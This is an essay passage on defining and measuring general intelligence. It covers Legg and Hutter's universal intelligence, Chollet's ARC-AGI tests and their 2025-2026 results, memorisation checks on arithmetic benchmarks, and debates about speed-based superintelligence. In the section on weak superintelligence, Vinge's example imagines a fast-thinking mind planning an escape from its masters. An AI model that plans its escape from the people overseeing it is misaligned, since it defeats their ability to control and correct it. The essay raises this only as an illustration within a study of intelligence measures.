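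These replies are reasonable for agents that are good at nearly everything. In the toy case, the specialist wins only if environment C has more than 60% of the total weight, a lopsided weighting like the one that would put a calculator ahead of an adult. But the choice of machine determines the weights, so when two agents have different strengths, even honest choices can rank them differently. Legg and Veness point out that a machine resembling a programming language built around lists would favour environments with list-like structures, while one built around logic would favour logical rules. A very simple machine would produce abstract puzzles like those in IQ tests, and a more complex one could include three-dimensional space and elementary physics. *Bias and No Free Lunch in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2011) proved that the measure is biased without a restriction on the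 choice of machine.

*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) raises a different problem with the weights. Almost all environments have a complexity of more than 100 bits, but an agent's score depends almost entirely on the simpler ones. Those can still be hard to understand. In the programming language Legg and Veness used, 100 bits is roughly 30 symbols, and they found many environments of that length incomprehensible. But a day of office work, with its conversations and documents, would surely take far more than 100 bits to specify, so being good at it would hardly affect the score directly.

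### From the formula to a test

Nobody can calculate universal intelligence exactly, because the formula depends on the complexity of each environment, meaning the length of the shortest program that produces it. To confirm that a program is the shortest, one would have to rule out every shorter one. Some of those programs never finish, and no general method can identify them all in advance. Legg and Hutter accept this and present the formula as a definition that a practical test can only approximate.

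An older test by José Hernández-Orallo, the C-test, avoids the problem by using a measure of complexity that also counts running time, which makes it computable. Test-takers have to find the next letter in a sequence. The sequence a, d, g, j continues with m and has a complexity of 9. The sequence a, a, z, c, y, e, x continues with g and is harder, at 12, because it interleaves two patterns, one going backwards through the alphabet and the other skipping forwards. Hernández-Orallo gave the test to people, and the results were plausible.

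The C-test measures only prediction, however. The test-taker's answers do not affect what comes next, so there is no need to explore or to give up a small reward now for a bigger one later. Constructing the test also takes a lot of computation. According to Legg and Veness, finding the complexity of a single 15-symbol program meant running more than two trillion programs.

Legg and Veness developed the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, or AIQ, which doesn't require calculating each environment's complexity. They generate programs at random, one symbol at a time, and use each as an environment. Short programs come up more often, so the sampling gives simple environments more weight. They discard any program that takes more than 1,000 steps to respond. They run each remaining program a second time with its rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random scores zero on average.

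They tested several learning programs, most of them on 10,000 sampled environments. With 100,000 turns per environment, the programs ranked as they had expected. The random agent scored lowest, followed by a program that ignored its observations, three increasingly sophisticated versions of a standard learning method, and finally MC-AIXI, a practical approximation of AIXI. MC-AIXI learned slowly and did not come first in shorter runs. Which agent looks more intelligent can therefore depend on how long they have to learn.

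AIQ is close to an operational test, because two observers who use the same programming language, number of environments and number of turns should get nearly the same score. But it has no pass mark, and Legg and Veness reported no human scores that could help set one. They also tried only one reference machine, although small changes to it made little difference. The results show that AIQ can rank simple learning programs sensibly, which is much easier than comparing a person to a savant system.

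Javier Insa-Cabrera and colleagues compared people with a simple learning algorithm, using a related test with very small environments of three, six or nine states. The people did no better than the algorithm. Legg and Veness suspect this is because the environments had random patterns, which suit algorithms better than people. The algorithm is very unlikely to have been as intelligent as the people, so the test probably missed most of what the people could do. A test that doesn't favour human abilities can still be a poor measure of general intelligence.

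### The lookup-table machine

Universal intelligence depends only on what an agent does, so a machine could in principle earn a high score from memory. Leike and Hutter proved this for a version of the measure in which later rewards count for less. A table of AIXI's first several actions for every possible history can come close to AIXI's score, and a longer table comes closer.

The philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), used such a machine to argue that intelligent behaviour does not prove intelligence. His target was the Turing test, which a machine passes if a judge cannot tell it from a person after exchanging typed messages with it for a fixed time. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, explains how Block's machine would work. Programmers prepare a sensible reply to every message the judge could type at every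 point in an hour-long conversation. When the judge types something, the machine finds the conversation so far in its table and prints the stored reply. It would also have to store realistic delays, because a person takes longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702.

The machine would pass, but Block concluded that it has "the intelligence of a toaster" and that all the intelligence it shows is its programmers'. In his view, whether behaviour is intelligent therefore depends partly on the processing that produces it. That processing need not be human. He thought it would be chauvinistic to deny that Martians were intelligent if they behaved as sensibly as people but had very different psychological mechanisms.

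No one could build the table. Just 26 letters and a space can form about 10^90 different messages of 63 characters. Hibbard's *Adversarial Sequence Prediction* cites an estimate that the universe contains at most 10^90 bits of information, so the table would not fit even if the conversation ended after one short message. Leaving out the gibberish, which makes up most of these messages, would not help much. If the judge had only 1,000 sensible things to say at each turn, there would still be 10^90 possible conversations after 30 turns.

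David Dowe and Alan Hájek proposed adding a size limit to the Turing test, so that a candidate would have to compress its knowledge. Compression usually requires finding rules, like the one Shereshevsky missed in his table of numbers. Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot thought the machine was already irrelevant because it was impossibly large. In their view, Turing was proposing a practical test, not a definition of thinking, and only a definition has to give the right answer in imaginary cases too.

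McDermott doubts that the table is as stupid as it looks. Suppose scientists wrote a program that worked like a human mind. A second program could work out the first one's reply to every possible conversation and store the replies in a table, as programmers sometimes do to avoid a slow calculation. McDermott argues that if the original program was intelligent, one cannot simply assume that the faster version is not. Block could reply that the thinking took place while the table was being filled, and that using the table no more requires thought than playing a recording of a concert requires a pianist. But McDermott is right that the simplicity of the lookup step proves little, since nearly all the complexity is in the table.

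*Behaviorism and psychologism* argues instead that the machine's linguistic behaviour reveals its lack of intelligence, so nobody needs to look inside it. McDermott identifies two conditions that make this plausible. The conversation must have a time limit, because the machine has nothing left to say once the hour is over. The judges must also not compare notes, or they might notice that the same table produced all the conversations. A person could keep talking, and might answer the same question differently the next day.

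Legg and Hutter count an agent as intelligent if it can succeed in a huge range of environments, whether it uses a clever algorithm or a gigantic table. This is sensible for anyone who wants to know what a system can do, but it relies on testing the agent in far more situations than it could have stored. Most real tests are much smaller. The answers to 1,000 multiple-choice questions with four options fit into 250 bytes, and a machine that had stored them would get full marks without being able to answer a new question. An examiner can rule out this kind of table without inspecting the machine by drawing new questions from a range too large to store.

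### Should the cost of an answer count?

A machine with unlimited time can also be very capable by trying every possible solution, and Legg and Hutter do not penalise it for this. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, nobody would call it more intelligent than the human just because its brain was smaller. They consider efficiency important to engineers but not part of intelligence. Their measure does favour agents that learn quickly from limited experience, because slow learners miss early rewards. *On the Definition of Intelligence* (Ng, 2025) also separates performance from efficiency, and allows a system that relies on memorisation or exhaustive search to count as intelligent.

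The rat example is a good reason not to divide performance by brain size, but a definition of intelligence can still limit computing resources. An exam, similarly, can give everyone three hours without awarding extra marks to those who finish in one. Hibbard wants the definition to include a physically realistic limit, which would exclude both the lookup table and AIXI but treat the rat and the human alike.

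In April 2002, AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed about how resource use bears on general intelligence. They were writing on SL4, a mailing list about superhuman intelligence. Goertzel took general intelligence to mean, roughly, the ability to solve many kinds of complex problems in many complex settings. He thought that evolution and some search programs had a kind of general intelligence, because they can be applied to almost any problem, but that they used too many resources. Human brains achieve far more with the same time and space.

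Yudkowsky (2002), in *Patterns and intelligence*, replied that such methods are generic rather than general. They can be applied to any problem, but they often fail and do little to make problems easier. For example, a locksmith can open any six-digit combination lock by trying all million combinations, but knowing that the owner used a date reduces the number to about 36,500. In Yudkowsky's view, knowledge contributes to general intelligence if it makes a wide range of problems easier to solve in this way.

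Yudkowsky and Goertzel disagreed because they defined a pattern differently. As Yudkowsky describes it, Goertzel's definition was a simpler representation of something similar. Yudkowsky preferred to define a pattern as a useful approximation that takes less computation. Similarity and simplicity alone don't show whether a program will help to solve a problem. A copy of a program with one instruction missing may look almost identical to the original but be useless, while a program written quite differently may produce exactly the same results.

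He used Kasparov and Deep Blue as an example. By his figures, Kasparov considered 1.8 moves per second and Deep Blue two billion, yet they played about equally well. Deep Blue's method was much simpler, so he thought it would have the stronger chess pattern under Goertzel's definition. Under his own definition, Kasparov's patterns were far stronger, because they let Kasparov ignore almost every move the computer had to examine. Even if the figure for Deep Blue were ten times too high, Kasparov would have needed to consider only about one move for every hundred million Deep Blue examined.

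Counting only the moves a player considers leaves out other work, however. Kasparov's brain did a great deal of work on each move, and he had practised for decades. Yudkowsky wondered whether a measure of moves per second could be applied to Kasparov at all. The problem is clearer with the lookup table. Once filled, it could find a reply with very little computation, so a measure that included only the work done during the test might rate it as extremely efficient. To exclude the table, the measure would also have to include its storage or the work of preparing the answers.

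Goertzel and Yudkowsky agreed that evolution is wasteful and that human brains are much more efficient. They disagreed over whether this makes brains more intelligent or only means they use less computation. Efficiency would hardly matter to an agent with unlimited computing power, but every real agent has limits, and one that can only search blindly will fail at most difficult problems. Efficiency therefore affects what an agent can achieve, even if we define intelligence purely by results.

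Kasparov's efficiency at chess does not show that he was generally intelligent, since a person could have the same skill and struggle with everything else. Yudkowsky's later definition of intelligence, "efficient cross-domain optimization", also requires ability across domains. An early wiki entry on the Alignment Forum, a website about AI safety, explains optimisation as steering the future towards a small set of preferred outcomes out of a great many possible ones. Deep Blue did this better than Kasparov at chess, but he would have done better in almost any other domain that matters, so according to the entry he is more intelligent.

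This definition rules out blind search, which is inefficient, and savant skills, which work in only one domain. To turn it into a test, someone would still have to choose the domains and decide which resources to count, such as computing time, storage, or the experience counted in Chollet's skill-acquisition efficiency. Even a small change of domain can show that a skill is narrow. Legg and Hutter note that if someone changed the rules of chess, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it.

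## Can a test reward learning and ignore stored skill?

Kasparov could have adapted to new rules because he had learned chess, whereas programmers had supplied everything Deep Blue knew about the game. *On the Measure of Intelligence*, by the AI researcher François Chollet (2019), bases its definition of intelligence on this difference. Nobody is born knowing chess, he argues, so anyone who plays it brilliantly must have been good at learning it. The same inference fails for a machine, because its developers can give it as much skill as they like without making it any better at learning.

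Developers can make a program skilled at a task by building in knowledge, as Deep Blue's programmers did, or by supplying more training data. Chollet imagines a program that stores past situations with a good response to each, and handles a new situation by copying the response to the most similar one. With enough examples, it could master any video game, even though it would be nearly as simple as a lookup table.

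OpenAI Five, a program that played the video game Dota 2, shows how much skill a program can gain from training data. It trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. But when OpenAI let the public play against it, people who were not champions found within days how to beat it reliably. It could also handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters.

### Priors, experience and generalisation difficulty

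Chollet defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, "the rate at which a learner turns its experience and priors into new skills". Priors are the relevant knowledge a learner has before starting a task. Experience is the relevant new information it receives while learning. Generalisation difficulty is how far the test goes beyond the training. If a child practises 3 × 4, the generalisation difficulty is zero for a test of 3 × 4 and higher for a test of 30 × 40.

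Chollet measures all three with Kolmogorov complexity, as Legg and Hutter did for environments. Suppose the shortest program that does a task well is 1,000 bits long, but 800 bits are enough if the program can draw on everything the learner starts with. The learner already has the other 200 bits, so its priors are 0.2. Generalisation difficulty is the fraction of the solution still missing given both the learner's starting knowledge and the simplest program that handles all the training examples.

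In simplified form, each task contributes

skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

to the learner's intelligence. The examiner multiplies this by the value of the task and averages the results over a chosen range of tasks.

Suppose Anna and Ben learn a new card game, and both reach a skill level of 0.9. Both had priors of 0.2, and the generalisation difficulty is 0.5. Each practice game provides 0.1 of experience. Anna needs three practice games and Ben needs seven, because he misses much of what he could learn from each game.

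| Learner | Skill | Generalisation difficulty | Priors | Experience | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Ben | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Program with the solution built in | 0.9 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Tournament results would not distinguish Anna, Ben and the program. By Chollet's measure, though, Anna did almost twice as well as Ben, and the program showed no intelligence because it had nothing left to work out.

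Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly, for the same reason that nobody can calculate universal intelligence. Chollet also considers it impractical to measure everything a learner already knows, so he recommends comparing only learners with similar priors. Someone still has to choose the tasks and their values. Chollet accepts that this choice is subjective and uses human tasks as the standard, because he thinks human intelligence is itself specialised.

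*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary in the form of a dialogue, accepts that skill-acquisition efficiency is one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that it covers everything people mean by the word. An experienced surgeon may learn a new operation quickly because she already knows most of it, and she would get little credit for this under Chollet's formula. That is sensible for judging how well she learns, but it doesn't help in deciding who should operate. Chollet wanted a definition that would lead to better tests, and he does not claim that his is the only true one.

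### Puzzles that nobody has seen before

Chollet's own test was the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each task shows about three pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The test-taker then applies the rule to a new grid and has to get every cell right. Grids have up to 30 rows and columns and ten colours. Here is a much smaller puzzle of the same kind, where R, G and B are red, green and blue cells and dots are empty ones:

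```
Example 1            Example 2            Test
R . B     . . .      . G .     . . .      B . .     ? ? ?
. . .  →  . . .      R . .  →  . . .      . . R  →  ? ? ?
. G .     R G B      . . .     R G .      B . .     ? ? ?
```

Most people would see that the coloured cells fall to the bottom. In the test grid, two blue cells fall in the same column, so one should land on top of the other. The answer has an empty top row, a blue cell on the left of the middle row, and a bottom row with blue on the left and red on the right. Neither example shows two coloured cells in one column, so a program that had learned only to put each column's colour in the bottom row would fit both examples but lose a blue cell in the test. The generalisation difficulty is this gap between fitting the examples and solving the test.

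The puzzles use no words or cultural knowledge. Chollet wanted them to require only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the idea that objects persist, simple counting and basic geometry. People and machines would then start with similar prior knowledge. Every task has its own rule, so memorising old answers should not help. Chollet also kept 200 tasks secret.

Among the weaknesses he listed was that he had not shown that people who do well on ARC also do well at anything else. He also suspected that there might be shortcuts, and a contestant soon found one. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the winner of the first contest, in 2020, solved about 20% of the secret tasks by trying combinations of ready-made operations. The programmer had supplied the operations, so much of that score came from priors.

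The foundation, which Chollet co-founded with Mike Knoop, released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. The format stayed the same, but *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) explains that the designers wanted fewer tasks that a system could solve with nearly trivial methods. More than 400 people tried the new tasks, which took about 300 seconds each on average, compared with 30 seconds for the old ones.

### Games without instructions

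ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with simple turn-based games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. A player might press a key, notice that a square moves, find that it stops at a wall, and guess that it has to reach a shape in the corner. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

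The score depends on how many actions the AI needs to finish each level, with later levels counting for more. The examiner divides the number of actions a fairly efficient human needed by the number the AI needed, then squares the result. An AI that takes 20 actions where the human took 10 gets 25% for that level, and one that takes 100 gets 1%, so trying everything is a very poor strategy. The designers also checked that random play would rarely win a level.

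A player learns something about the game from every action, so counting actions is a practical way to measure experience. The count does not measure priors or how much the player thinks. An AI can reason for any length of time between moves without losing points.

ARC Prize often says that humans can solve 100% of the games. The designers considered using a game only if at least two of the ten people who tried it finished every level. Some people could therefore solve each game, but a typical person might not finish them all.

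### How quickly the scores rose

A model plays the game through software called a harness, which passes it each new grid and sends back its move. The standard harness lets the model keep only the notes it writes. The adapted harness, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, also lets the model use the memory features its developer designed.

| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard | ARC-AGI-3, adapted |
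|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | o3 | 3% | – | – |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | – | – |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 0.5% | – |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 7.8% | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | – | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% | 70.3% | 100% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | – | 81.2% | – |

Opus 4.6 scored highest of the four leading models that the foundation tested at the launch of ARC-AGI-3. Faisal (2026) reported the November scores on the games in *ARC Prize 2026*. An earlier report had put Fable 5.2 at 79%. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted ARC Prize's figure of 95.8% in November in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

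The September result surprised the people who ran the test, who had expected that an AI able to finish the games would still need far more actions than a person. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize reports that Astra, with the adapted harness, used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Astra wrote compact notes on each game's rules, the positions of objects and its planned moves.

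### What did the adapted setup change?

The Next Web article *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* treats the difference between 62.7% and 99.9% as a reason to distrust the higher score. Whether that distrust is justified depends on what the harness added.

OpenAI had raised the issue in July in its post *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*. GPT-5.6 thinks privately before each move, but the standard harness discarded these thoughts after every action and cut off the oldest part of a long game. OpenAI kept the thoughts and summarised the old material, as it does for ordinary users. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that fair comparisons need one setup without special settings for each company. ARC Prize now publishes both scores.

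Neither setting gives the model any information about the games. Removing them is a little like making a person solve a long puzzle while forgetting every thought they hadn't written down. The settings alone can't explain Astra's score, because they only tripled GPT-5.6's low score. The adapted score therefore seems a fair measure of what Astra can do as people use it. The standard score is better for comparing companies. It also shows that Astra was much worse at deciding what to write down than a person with an ordinary memory would need to be.

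A harness can also contain strategies for the games, which is a much better reason for distrust. The foundation tested a harness built by researchers who had seen three of the public games. The harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from zero to 97.1% in a variant of one public game, but in another game the score was zero with or without it. Zeng, Wang and colleagues report in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that older Claude models scored 99% on the easier public games when made to write each game's rules as a program and test it. The models themselves had not changed, so some of the intelligence behind such a score belongs to the people who thought of the method.

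### The cost of a solution

ARC Prize spent $18,817 on the run in which Astra scored 99.9%. If that paid for one attempt at each of the 55 games in the set, each game cost about $340. Human participants received about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses, so Astra cost roughly 27 times as much per game, although it needed fewer actions.

A high cost can be a sign that a system is searching blindly, and in 2019 Chollet suggested that some applications might need a measure that includes computation, though his own formula leaves it out. In this case, the higher score cost less. Astra's best run with the standard harness cost $26,098 and scored 62.7%, and it did better for less money when it retained its earlier reasoning.

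Cost has also fallen quickly. In December 2025 Opus 4.5 cost $2.20 per ARC-AGI-2 task, according to ARC Prize, and the winner of that year's contest scored 24% at $0.20 per task. A year later the winning entry scored 91.25%, again on the limited hardware the contest allows.

A very low cost is not evidence of intelligence either. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, describe a program without a neural network that solves 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks for $0.000035 each. It is cheap partly because its built-in pattern-matchers for core knowledge reduce how much it has to search. By Chollet's measure, those priors count against it.

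### Training for the format

Keeping the tasks secret stops developers from storing the answers, but they can still train a model for the format. The foundation describes a process in which a model generates new puzzles, solves them, checks the solutions and trains on the successful reasoning, perhaps millions of times. The secret puzzles then differ little from the ones it trained on, even though the model has never seen any of them.

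The foundation believes that something like this happened with the first two versions, deliberately or not. During one test, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think received grids of plain numbers without being told that they came from ARC. Its reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC uses for those numbers. This is good evidence that the model had learned from ARC material, but it does not show how much its score depended on that.

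Contest entries openly prepare for the format. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3 on the public leaderboards. It learned nothing from the test games in advance, but it had instructions for recording confirmed and rejected rules, and some of its training used recordings of earlier attempts. Frieder attributes the result to many such design choices.

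The most telling entry may be a much weaker model that Faisal mentions, which has only 76 million parameters, was trained from scratch, and scored 35.69% on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard. Opus 4.5, which could write software and discuss law, had scored about the same a year before. The 76-million-parameter model can hardly do anything except grid puzzles. If so, it has a savant skill in a test that was meant to exclude savant skills, and a moderate score on ARC-AGI-2 is not sufficient for general intelligence.

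Astra's score may not be of the same kind, because ARC-AGI-3 is harder to prepare for. Only 25 games are public, and the designers deliberately made the secret ones different. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about AI, called the result impressive. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he says the key question is how robust the ability is, and he expects many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports that when the next version reached 100%, users were still finding faults in it.

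### Changing a familiar problem

Another way to detect stored answers is to alter a problem that a model may have seen. Chase and Ericsson did this with S.F. when they replaced digits with letters. For language models, researchers have often altered questions from GSM8K, a collection of school arithmetic problems that has been online since 2021.

In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Hugh Zhang and colleagues wrote about 1,200 new problems in the style of an existing test and checked that people found them about as hard as the old ones. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems. The drop tended to be larger for models that were more likely to reproduce the text of the old problems, which suggests that they had memorised some of it. The best models of the time scored almost as well on the new problems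 as on the old ones.

In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 of the old problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. Most models did somewhat worse on these. In another experiment, they added a remark that made no difference to the answer. In a problem about how many kiwis a man picked over three days, the remark was that five of them were rather small, and several models subtracted the five. Scores fell by up to 65 points, and OpenAI's o1-preview, one of the strongest models tested, dropped from about 95% to 77%.

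Desi Ivanova and colleagues replied in *Towards More Rigorous Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) that for most models, the drop after changing only the numbers was small enough to be due to chance. The new numbers also tended to be larger, which makes the arithmetic harder for anyone. An altered problem is a fair test of memorisation only if it is no harder than the original, and Zhang and colleagues had taken more care to ensure this.

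The irrelevant remarks had a much larger effect, but memorisation is not the only possible explanation. School problems rarely contain useless information, so a model may have learned to use every number in a problem. Children make this mistake too. The mistake is still a failure of reasoning, because someone who pictured the kiwis would know to include the small ones in the total.

All of these models are at least two years old, so the results are poor evidence about current ones. The method also has a limit that better models don't remove. Changing the numbers catches a system that has stored the answer, but a system that has stored a procedure for that type of problem, as a calculator has, would still pass easily.

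### Repairing the test or moving the standard?

ARC Prize has responded to each success with a new version of its test, and is developing ARC-AGI-4 for early 2027. Critics of AI have often been accused of changing the standard in this way after a machine meets it. Chollet answered in 2019 that chess programs had never met the real standard, because people valued a chess player's ability to learn, and the programs reached the same skill without it.

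That answer is reasonable when a new version closes a shortcut and ordinary people can still pass. ARC-AGI-2 mostly fits, since a simple search could solve many of the old tasks, though the new ones also require more reasoning. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the tests, describes each version as a response to weaknesses that progress had revealed. ARC-AGI-3 made it harder to train for the format and also added new demands, such as exploring and working out the goal. The idea behind these demands predates machines' success on the tests. Chollet wrote in 2019 that a better test would let the test-taker interact with each task and measure how much feedback it needed.

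ARC Prize also said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove general intelligence. It repeated this in September, noting that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. Still, the foundation had set a pass mark of matching human action efficiency on unfamiliar games, and Astra essentially reached it with the adapted harness. People who thought this particular ability was what machines lacked now have good reason to change their minds.

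According to Faisal, ARC-AGI-4 will test for invention, meaning the creation of new ideas. We will need human results to tell whether this repairs the test or changes the standard for general intelligence. If most people can pass after a few minutes with no training, the test will measure another ordinary ability that machines lack. If only exceptional people can pass, a machine might fail and still be as generally intelligent as most of us.

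## Would more speed and memory make a mind more than humanly intelligent?

Transhuman intelligence is intelligence beyond the human range, in an enhanced person or a machine. The easiest way to imagine it is as an ordinary human mind with more memory and speed, which memorisers and calculators already have. In the 1990s, transhumanists disagreed about whether such a mind would be more intelligent or would be an ordinary mind that worked faster.

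### Weak and strong superintelligence

The mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge drew the distinction that most of them used. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) called a mind that thinks like a human but faster "weakly superhuman". He thought such a mind could still be dangerous. He imagined a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than his masters and could spend five years planning an escape while less than three minutes passed for them.

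Strong superhumanity would require a better kind of thinking. Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, running at very high speed, would reach any human insight after a thousand years of dog life. In *FAQ*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) described an upload, a copy of a human brain running on a computer, that runs at a thousand times the normal speed and can think a thousand times as many thoughts in a day. Using the same example as Vinge, he wrote that no speed-up would make a dog's brain equivalent to a human one, and that some people think a strong superintelligence could be just as far beyond us. He added that the line between weak and strong superintelligence might not be clear-cut.

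In a debate on the Extropians list, collected in *Singularity* (1998), Vinge wrote that speeding up uploaded people would give "only weak superhumanity", because they would not become much greater within themselves. They would still seem superhuman to everyone else. He had argued in 1993 that a mind whose capacity never grew would resemble a repeating tape loop after a few thousand years. A mind running at a million times human speed would live through three thousand years in little more than a day.

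In 1997, the researcher Anders Sandberg described the same difference as one between finding good solutions and solving many problems in a given time. Speed improves only the second. A timed exam doesn't separate the two, because someone who thinks a thousand times faster effectively has six weeks to complete a one-hour paper. Their high score could come from better thinking or just from having more time to think.

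### Criteria for transhuman intelligence

Processing power is a poor measure of intelligence, so a faster mind is not more intelligent by definition. Robert Freitas's Sentience Quotient rates how efficiently something processes information on a logarithmic scale, and humans score about 13. In Overcoming Bias' *Did Hofstadter explain the remark?*, a commenter pointed out that a Josephson junction, a tiny superconducting switch, scores around 23. That makes the switch ten billion times as efficient as a human, though it is not smart at all. In *Taking Intelligent Machines Seriously*, Bostrom rejected a critic's claim that he equated intelligence with processing power and speed.

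Other criteria concern what a mind can do. To see whether they exclude savant skills, imagine a woman called Clara who has read an entire university library and remembers every word, but reasons no better than Peek did.

In the 1960s the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Clara does not meet this definition, since most adults can explain proverbs better than she can. A machine that surpassed everyone at everything except writing jokes would not meet it either. Good used the definition to argue that such a machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, leading to an "intelligence explosion". But that argument depends only on the ability to design machines, so a system with a savant skill for machine design might start the process without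 being ultraintelligent.

Bostrom's 1998 definition requires a superintelligence to be far better than the most capable people "in practically every field", including wisdom, social skills and creativity in science. Clara would win a quiz in almost any field but do badly in all three of these. Her recall could make up for those weaknesses in Brown's total of mental abilities, but not in Bostrom's field-by-field comparison. The word "practically" is useful because a careful adult can already play noughts and crosses perfectly, so no agent can do better. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties*, a reference page on AI safety, deals with this by also accepting performance that is as good as possible. Neither definition lists every field or gives a pass mark, so observers could still disagree about a candidate with more even abilities than Clara.

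*Staring Into the Singularity*, an essay Yudkowsky announced to the Extropians list in November 1996 (Yudkowsky, 1996, *Sites*), defines smartness by what a mind finds obvious, what it finds obvious in retrospect, what it can invent and what it can comprehend. Each mind has "semantic primitives", ideas it grasps in a single step, and it understands more complicated things by combining them.

Inventing something is usually harder than understanding it. Yudkowsky compared this gap to the difference between P and NP in computer science. Roughly, P is the set of problems a computer can solve quickly, and NP is the set whose answers it can check quickly. Checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication, but finding the factors of 8,051 takes most people much longer.

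Many facts that other people would have to look up would be obvious to Clara. But she could remember a proof without understanding it, so an examiner would have to test her on material she had never read. Someone on the list objected that Yudkowsky had offered no way to measure smartness. Yudkowsky answered that the SAT, an American university admissions test, measures the ability to trace single causal links, and that a Rubik's Cube could probably measure how well someone handles visual ideas. He gave no evidence for either, and Clara could solve the cube using memorised sequences of moves.

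Yudkowsky's later essay *Singularity Fun Theory* (2002) argued that smarter minds are better at generalising. A person who has mastered the ordinary cube would treat a four-dimensional version as a completely new problem, while a transhuman mind would see it as already solved. Clara's memorised moves would not work on the new puzzle. A better test could therefore measure transfer by how much practice a person needs on the second puzzle after mastering the first.

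The philosopher David Pearce has a longer list, which the website Qualia Computing reproduces. He thinks full superintelligence requires a unified experience of the world, a self, the ability to take other people's perspectives, a sense of what is important, the ability to solve problems in many states of consciousness, and the rule-following ability that IQ tests measure. In his view, faster processors would clearly improve rule-following, but their effect on the rest is uncertain. Clara has a self and a unified experience, as nearly everyone does. Few people could solve problems in many states of consciousness, and this ability would be hard to test because an examiner can observe only behaviour.

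Pearce asks what separates calendar prodigies from Grigori Perelman, who proved the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem about the shapes of spaces. He answers that intelligence includes understanding what matters, though he concedes that people disagree strongly about what does. This doesn't fully explain the difference, because Perelman's proof would have been just as hard to find if nobody had cared about the conjecture. A more important difference is that a calendar prodigy can apply the same pattern to every date, while Perelman had to construct an argument that nobody had found before.

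A sense of what matters is more useful as a criterion within a single problem. Clara remembers millions of facts and has to recognise which few are relevant to the question. An examiner could give her a thousand-page legal file and ask which pages decide the case, which she could not work out from perfect recall alone.

### How speed and memory might change the kind of thinking

The dog is a persuasive example partly because dogs, unlike people, can't follow written instructions. Bostrom (1997) based an argument on this human ability in *Genius dogs*. With enough paper, time and patience, an ordinary person could carry out any computer program by hand. If everything a superintelligence does is computable, a person who was sped up enough could do the same by following the right program. Bostrom thought the program might even be short enough to memorise.

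He added, not very seriously, that dogs could do it too. Someone would train twenty poodles to push with a paw in response to coloured lights, upload them, and have them carry out the program one simple step at a time. If a few got bored and made mistakes, the majority's answer would count.

In a follow-up message, Bostrom agreed that only the whole system would be superintelligent, not the dogs. He compared it to John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese produces sensible Chinese replies by following rules. Likewise, if an accelerated person followed a program without understanding it, any superintelligence would belong to the whole system, not to the person. The argument therefore shows only that speed and memory would be enough with the right program.

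However, an accelerated thinker might be able to find the program. Damien Sullivan suggested that we already have a universal method, which is to try many things, keep what works best and repeat. Evolution produced human brains this way, but it took billions of years and an enormous number of organisms, so a thousandfold speed-up might be nowhere near enough to repeat the process by blind search.

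Vinge's 1993 essay contains a better argument that speed matters, although he used it to predict rapid progress. Animals can adapt, but often no faster than natural selection allows. People can imagine what would happen if they tried something, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. An engineer can reject a hundred bridges without building any of them. Both processes try alternatives and keep the good ones, but human planning is so much faster that it seems like a different kind of process. Finney added in the *Singularity* debate that computers could run faster, larger and more detailed simulations than a person can imagine.

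Hanson objected in the same debate that human progress had accelerated over a hundred thousand years without human brains getting faster, while a century of faster computers had not accelerated it much. Finney replied that the total power of computers might still have been too small to matter. Hanson's point is good evidence that knowledge and organisation can matter more than speed, but it doesn't show what a much faster mind could do with the same knowledge.

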